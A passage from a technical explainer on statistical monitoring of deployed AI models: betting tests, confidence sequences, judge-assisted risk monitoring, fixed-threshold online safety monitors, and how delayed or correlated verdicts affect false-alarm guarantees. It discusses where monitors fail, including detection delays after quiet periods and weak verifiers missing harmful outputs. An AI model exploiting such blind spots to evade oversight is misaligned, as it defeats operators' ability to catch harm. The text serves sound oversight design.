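Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) were the first to pose this monitoring problem in terms of harmful shifts, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They argued that an alarm should ignore changes in the data that do not harm the model's performance. Their null hypothesis is that the running average of the expected loss never exceeds the model's original risk by more than a chosen tolerance.

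Podkopaev and Ramdas base their test on a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that are all correct at once with a set probability. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of error each time someone computes it, so an operator who checks daily will eventually see a wrong one. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that any of the intervals is ever wrong is at most 5%. Its lower end can be found by running a betting test against every possible rate and taking the highest rate rejected so far, but this assumes the average rate is constant. For an average that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, which requires independent outputs but lets their distribution change.

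The alarm sounds when a lower bound on the current risk exceeds an upper bound on the original risk plus the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of error, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and tested for a 10% rise in errors. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although people would find those images the easiest to read. In a second experiment, a system gave each photograph a set of labels that included the correct one at least 90% of the time, and the test tolerated a five-point drop in that rate. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off the alarm.

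The paper's simulations measured the original risk on 1,000 examples, which added a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. That margin is workable with a five-point tolerance, but it is 25 times the assistant's target. The assistant's operator should use the paper's other option, a fixed limit that needs no estimate of the original risk.

#### Adding a judge model

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, by Zhang and colleagues, tests the same null hypothesis but adds a judge model's verdicts to the human ones. They monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 that only the judge had labelled. Harder questions began at step 200, and the running average passed its limit at step 280. The test raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only true labels.

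Alarms came sooner with a better judge, at about step 450 on average with GPT-4.1, compared with 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model. The accepted false-alarm probability was 25% in most of these experiments, which is high for an alarm that might shut down a service. Lowering it would delay all the alarms.

#### Credit from quiet periods

A running average has the same weakness as a long-run guarantee. In the earlier example of 90 quiet days followed by 10,000 harmful releases a day, the running average doesn't reach 0.1% until the end of day 100, so a test has no violation to detect before then.

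The betting test's null hypothesis is already false on day 91, but with a fixed bet of 1.001, 90 clean days shrink the wealth to about e^(−180), and the test needs 15 days of the attack to recover. This is why the detection delay that Timans and colleagues derive grows with the length of the quiet period. Their estimated bet drops to zero whenever the average of past losses is below the limit, which protects the wealth. But if that average covers the whole history, betting doesn't resume until about day 100. Estimating the bet from recent verdicts solves this problem, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds because the bet depends only on past data.

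Alternatively, the operator can start a new test every day and respond to the first one that raises an alarm. The chance of a false alarm then grows over time, so the guarantee limits how often false alarms occur. With an alarm level of 365, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 365 days. Detecting a doubled rate would take about 15,000 reviews instead of 7,700. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents another test for harmful shifts, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in risk.

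### A test for every threshold

Timans and colleagues run a separate betting test for each candidate threshold and keep a list of the thresholds not yet rejected. If the list becomes empty, no threshold meets the limit and the model needs more substantial changes.

The experiments covered three problems, with a 10% limit on the error rate and a 10% limit on the probability of a false alarm. In the first, a network had to recognise images unlike its training data as these became more common. In the second, satellite images changed over five years as land use changed, and in the third, a ship's gas turbine gradually wore out. An alarm based on the plain average of past losses often sounded too early. The betting test stayed within the false-alarm limit, and on the satellite and turbine data it was the fastest of the methods that did so.

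The guarantee applies to each threshold separately. With 100 independent tests at 5% each, at least one false rejection would be almost certain in the worst case. The assistant can avoid this because a stricter release threshold never has a higher loss. If every test uses the same bets, the test for a stricter threshold also never has more wealth than the test for a looser one. A safe threshold can then be rejected only if the loosest safe one is rejected too, which has a probability of at most 5%. The assistant's random reviews include withheld outputs, so they supply verdicts for every threshold. A threshold that stays on the list may still be unsafe, because its test may not have enough evidence to reject it yet.

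### A fixed threshold that raises alarms

Sequential tests can also monitor a single output as the model writes it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a much simpler monitor. A verifier model scores the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. Static risk control sets that threshold from labelled examples so that the monitor flags at most a chosen share of safe outputs.

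The alternative, e-valuator, tracks how much more likely the scores so far are for an unsafe output than for a safe one. This ratio plays the same role as the gambler's wealth. One version raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/δ, and another learns its threshold from extra data.

The first comparison used mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant a wrong final answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and the older Mistral-7B solved 26%. The fixed thresholds caught roughly the same share of wrong solutions as the sequential tests, but earlier, about halfway through the solution. The 1/δ version exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions when that limit was 5% or 10%. Ville's inequality applies to the true likelihood ratio, but e-valuator has to estimate that ratio.

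Results on harmful content depended mainly on the verifier. On FineHarm, a set of single-turn exchanges, the verifier had been trained specifically to spot harm in unfinished text, and the monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, Llama Guard supplied the scores, and every monitor caught fewer than 80%. The fixed thresholds were faster on both datasets and caught the most on FineHarm, but e-valuator's second version caught the most on the red-teaming conversations.

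This is good evidence for a simple threshold when the traffic resembles the calibration data, as the guarantee assumes. It doesn't show that a fixed threshold can replace the betting test, since the experiments didn't include drift. The fixed threshold is also used to judge a single output without a verdict on it, whereas the betting test uses verdicts on many outputs to check whether their harm rate is too high.

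*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how such thresholds can fail for AI agents. If each step of a safe task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one. Calibration must therefore use whole tasks, not individual steps. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 5% of safe tasks have false alarms takes at least 59 independent safe tasks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate and measured rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data.

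### Late and correlated verdicts

The betting test's null hypothesis is that each output's probability of being harmful, given all earlier losses, is at most 0.1%. If the operator wants to test this, late verdicts only delay the alarm, because the test processes verdicts in the order of the outputs and the same proof applies. Autocorrelation doesn't invalidate the test either. If one harmful release raises the next output's probability of being harmful above 0.1%, the null is false and an alarm is correct.

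An operator might prefer a weaker null, in which each output's expected loss is at most α given the information available at its release. With a three-day delay, that information excludes verdicts on the last three days of outputs. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses a null of this kind for forecasts made h steps ahead. Even the best possible three-day forecasts have overlapping errors, so a test shouldn't treat that overlap as evidence of poor calibration.

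The proof can fail under this weaker null when losses are correlated. Suppose requests arrive in groups of five near-copies, and each output gets its verdict three days after release. All five outputs in a group are harmful with probability 0.1%, and otherwise none are. Every output then has a 0.1% chance of harm at release, so the weaker null is true. But each harmful output doubles the wealth, so a harmful group multiplies it by 32, which can set off the alarm by itself. The probability of a false alarm rises from at most 5% to about 44%.

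#### Splitting the test

The usual fix is to interleave h separate tests, as described earlier for adaptive conformal inference. The combined evidence is the average of their wealths.

This average has an expected value of at most 1 at any time fixed in advance, but its expected value can exceed 1 if the operator uses the results to decide when to stop. Each test is fair only given what was known at its own releases. An operator who watches all the tests can use one test's result to predict another's, and can stop when the average happens to be high. Arnold and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds again h − 1 steps after the decision to stop, once the remaining outcomes have been included.

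They also describe two ways to stop immediately. One multiplies the average by the lowest multiplier that any pending outcome could produce, an approach that Henzi and Ziegel used implicitly. The other replaces each test's wealth with its highest value so far and raises the alarm level by a factor of e × ln h.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test whether one forecaster is better than another on average, rather than at every step. For forecasts one step ahead, they construct a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when the user stops. They have no direct equivalent for longer horizons, so they combine the interleaved tests into a p-value that is valid at any stopping time, which they can then convert into the same kind of evidence.

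| Method | What the null conditions on | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Single betting test | all earlier losses | whenever the operator stops |
| Single betting test | what was known at release | no general guarantee if losses are correlated |
| Average of h tests | what was known at release | at a fixed time, or h − 1 steps after deciding to stop |
| Average times the lowest pending multiplier | what was known at release | whenever the operator stops |
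| Average of highest wealths, alarm level × e ln h | what was known at release | at the first crossing |
| Combined p-value | what was known at forecast time, averaged over forecasts | whenever the user stops |

#### What splitting means for the assistant

Splitting the assistant's reviews one by one would be impractical. It would require about 6,000 tests, one for each review pending at any time, and each would get one new verdict every three days. If the rate doubled, the tests' average wealth would take about 25 years to reach 20 with the same bet as before.

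Daily batches work much better. Each day's multiplier becomes 1 + κ(m − α), where m is the share of that day's reviews that found a harmful release. Because correlation within a day doesn't affect the expected value of m, and Monday's verdicts aren't all available until Friday, only four tests are needed. If the rate doubles and reviews are independent, the average wealth reaches 20 after about three weeks of reviews.

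To stop at the first crossing, the operator would have to raise the alarm level from 20 to about 75, which adds roughly another week. Using the lowest pending multiplier instead would require the average to exceed 300, because with the best daily bet, a day without any harm multiplies a test's wealth by about 0.06. The single test needs only four days of reviews, but its false-alarm guarantee then holds only under the stricter null, which counts a short burst of related harmful outputs as a violation.
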